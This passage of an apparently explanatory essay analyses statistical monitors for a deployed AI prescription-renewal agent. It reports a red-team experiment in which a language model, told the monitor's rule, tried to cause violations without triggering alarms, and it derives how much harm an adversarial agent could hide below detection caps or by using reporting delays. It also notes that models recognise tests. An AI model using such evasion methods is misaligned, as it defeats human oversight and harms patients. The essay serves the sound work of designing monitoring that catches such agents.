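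The threat from such agents is plausible, but nobody knows how likely it is. The agents are still hypothetical, since the models in these experiments caused violations only because Singh told them to. But models can already recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models ranked a test transcript as more test-like than a real one 76% to 89% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. Recognising a test doesn't prove bad intent, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same.

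Utah's prescription pilot also plans to check its agent less over time, though nothing suggests that the agent is adversarial. In March 2026, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* criticised the lack of any plan for independent evaluation after deployment, although the state has since begun a review. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* leaves most outcome measures to the later phases. If the state collects them, these measures could help detect an agent that waits to cause harm, because good results from the first phase wouldn't show how such an agent behaves later.

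### Monitoring that can withdraw approval

Singh's positive result applies when monitoring continues and the operator can permanently withdraw approval. It uses an e-process, the running measure of evidence that works like a gambler betting that the agent is harmful. In this *mixture* monitor, the gambler splits the initial £1 equally among many harmful rates between the normal rate and 100%. The operator withdraws approval if the gambler's money reaches £20, which has at most a 5% chance of ever happening with a normal agent.

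One of the bets will always be close to the rate the agent actually produces, so the agent can't escape by choosing a rate the monitor wasn't designed for. If α is the permitted chance of wrongly withdrawing approval, the agent can keep its approval only while its excess harms stay below roughly:

√(2 × H × p × (1 − p) × log(H/α))

This approximation works when the excess is small compared with the normal number of bad outcomes. The limit applies to every possible sequence of outcomes, so it holds whether the harm is steady or comes in bursts, and even if the agent can see the gambler's current total.

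A monitor that bets on only one rate has no such protection. Suppose it bets only on a doubling of the odds, and the agent's rate is a steady 1.2%. The evidence then tends to fall, as it does on the CUSUM chart tuned to doubled odds, and the chance that the monitor ever withdraws approval is at most 22%. If it never does, the agent causes about 730 excess visits a year indefinitely. If visits ran at 1.2%, the mixture monitor would withdraw approval within 83 days' worth of results, after about 166 excess visits.

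An ordinary CUSUM tuned to doubled odds would catch this fault sooner, after about 35 days of results, but it would also eventually withdraw approval from a normal agent.

If the harm is steady, the CUSUM has its own square-root limit, which is the peak at moderate harm calculated earlier. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025) proved in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* that an adversary who knows the average time between false alarms reaches this peak by making the size of the change about one over the square root of that time.

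*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) extends the analysis to data that arrive one case at a time. Quadrupling the time between false alarms normally adds only a fixed amount to the detection delay, but it can quadruple the delay if an adversary responds by making the harm subtler.

### The monitoring experiment

Singh also tested the mixture and single-rate monitors live. In each of 48 matched sets of runs, an agent had up to 24 banking tasks while a language model tried to cause as many violations as possible. In the monitored runs, the language model knew the monitor's exact rule and could see its current value. An alarm ended the run.

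| | Runs stopped | Violations per run | Tasks carried out per run | Violations per task carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 of 48 | 12.00 | 24.00 | 0.50 |
| Single-rate monitor | 38 of 48 | 4.71 | 16.69 | 0.28 |
| Mixture monitor | 45 of 48 | 3.81 | 12.21 | 0.31 |

The mixture monitor cut violations by 68%, but about half of the tasks went undone. If violations had continued at 0.50 per task over the 12.21 tasks carried out, there would have been about 6.1. So stopping work prevented roughly 5.9 of the 8.2 violations avoided, and the other 2.3 were avoided because the language model committed fewer violations per task to avoid an alarm. The mixture monitor allowed fewer violations in total than the single-rate monitor only because it stopped runs earlier, and it allowed slightly more per task carried out.

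Neither monitor raised an alarm in 48 control runs without interference. This is weak evidence about false alarms, because those runs contained no violations, whereas some patients will always go to hospital even when a prescription agent is good. A stronger opponent than the language model is also possible. Singh calculated that an ideal one would average 5.62 violations against the mixture monitor.

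For a prescription service, the undone tasks would be patients waiting for medicine unless doctors took over.

### What a square-root limit allows in a year

For the prescription agent's 365,000 requests a year and a 5% chance of wrongly withdrawing approval, Singh's published formula caps the excess at about 2,700 visits. This cap is too loose to be very useful, because the formula has to hold for any normal rate and is very conservative when bad outcomes are rare. A more precise condition in Singh's proof gives a cap of about 343 visits, so the agent could have a bad-outcome rate of up to 1.094% for the whole year without losing its approval.

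The table applies the more precise condition to larger services.

| Requests a day | Expected visits in a year | Cap on excess visits | Corresponding rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,650 | 343 | 1.094% |
| 10,000 | 36,500 | 1,150 | 1.032% |
| 100,000 | 365,000 | 3,850 | 1.011% |
| 1,000,000 | 3,650,000 | 12,800 | 1.0035% |

An agent handling a million requests a day could cause one extra hospital visit for every 28,500 requests, or about 12,800 a year, without any clinic noticing or any patient having reason to suspect it. That would affect far more people than the doctor Harold Shipman harmed.

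Pooling cases still greatly reduces the harm an agent could hide. If 1,000 deployments each handled 1,000 requests a day and had separate monitors, each could cause 343 excess visits, or 343,000 in total. A single monitor for all of them would limit the total to 12,800.

These caps assume that the operator knows the expected rate exactly. The effect of an error in that rate grows in proportion to the number of cases. Suppose the true normal rate is 1%, but the operator sets the expected rate at 1.05% to be safe. That permits about 180 more excess visits a year at 1,000 requests a day, and about 180,000 more at a million requests a day.

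The random comparison group therefore has to grow with the service. If doctors handle 100 requests a day, a year of results gives the expected visit rate to within about 10%. For the smallest service in the table, 10% of the expected visits is 365, about the same as the statistical cap. For the largest, it is 365,000, nearly 30 times the cap.

Singh's proof also assumes that the operator learns each outcome before the next case. With the 30-day wait, an agent that doubled the odds of a visit could cause 294 excess visits, as calculated earlier, before the operator withdrew its approval.

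### Harm that a rate can't catch in time

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes low-stakes problems from catastrophes in *low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about the system's average behaviour over a long period. For these situations, Christiano proposes keeping the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to the order of:

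ρ × k × √T

Here T is the number of decisions, ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results. These quantities also matter for outcome monitoring, although Christiano is describing a goal for training. For the prescription agent, k is at least 30,000 because results take 30 days to arrive. Getting them in 15 days would halve that minimum.

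The limit is useful only when the damage the agent can do during that wait is small compared with everything at stake. A single catastrophic act violates this condition. Suppose the agent approved a lethal dose for all 1,000 of one day's patients. The deaths would be in the news long before the 30-day records were complete, and even a chart that updated instantly could raise an alarm only after people had died. Preventing such an act depends on the action checks described at the start, which could block dangerous doses and cap the number of daily dose changes.

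Harm can also affect people or outcomes that nobody counts. A drug that makes drivers drowsy might lead them to injure pedestrians, whose hospital visits wouldn't appear on the agent's chart because they were never its patients. Christiano warns that even when every decision is low-stakes, things can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand".

Counting more outcomes makes the test on each one only slightly less sensitive. If ten outcomes, each as common as hospital visits, shared the same 5% chance of a false withdrawal, the cap on each would rise from 343 to about 367. It is harder to think of the right outcomes and get the data, and an adversarial agent needs to find only one kind of harm that the operator overlooked.

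Some harm takes years to appear. Stanford Law School points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, and that automatic renewal could remove this opportunity. A patient who misses a check-up might learn about a cancer several years later than they otherwise would. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 leads to a serious illness that appears five years later. When the first cases emerge, the agent will already have handled about 1.8 million requests, and switching it off would protect future patients but not the roughly 1,800 people who are already ill or will become ill.

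The operator can look for earlier signs, such as a fall in the share of patients who have had a check-up in the past year, but only if it knows which signs to look for. It should also keep a list of which patients the lottery sent to doctors and which to the agent, and arrange for researchers to link that list to health records years later. Because the lottery assigned patients at random, researchers could then compare the two groups on outcomes that nobody had thought of when the agent launched.
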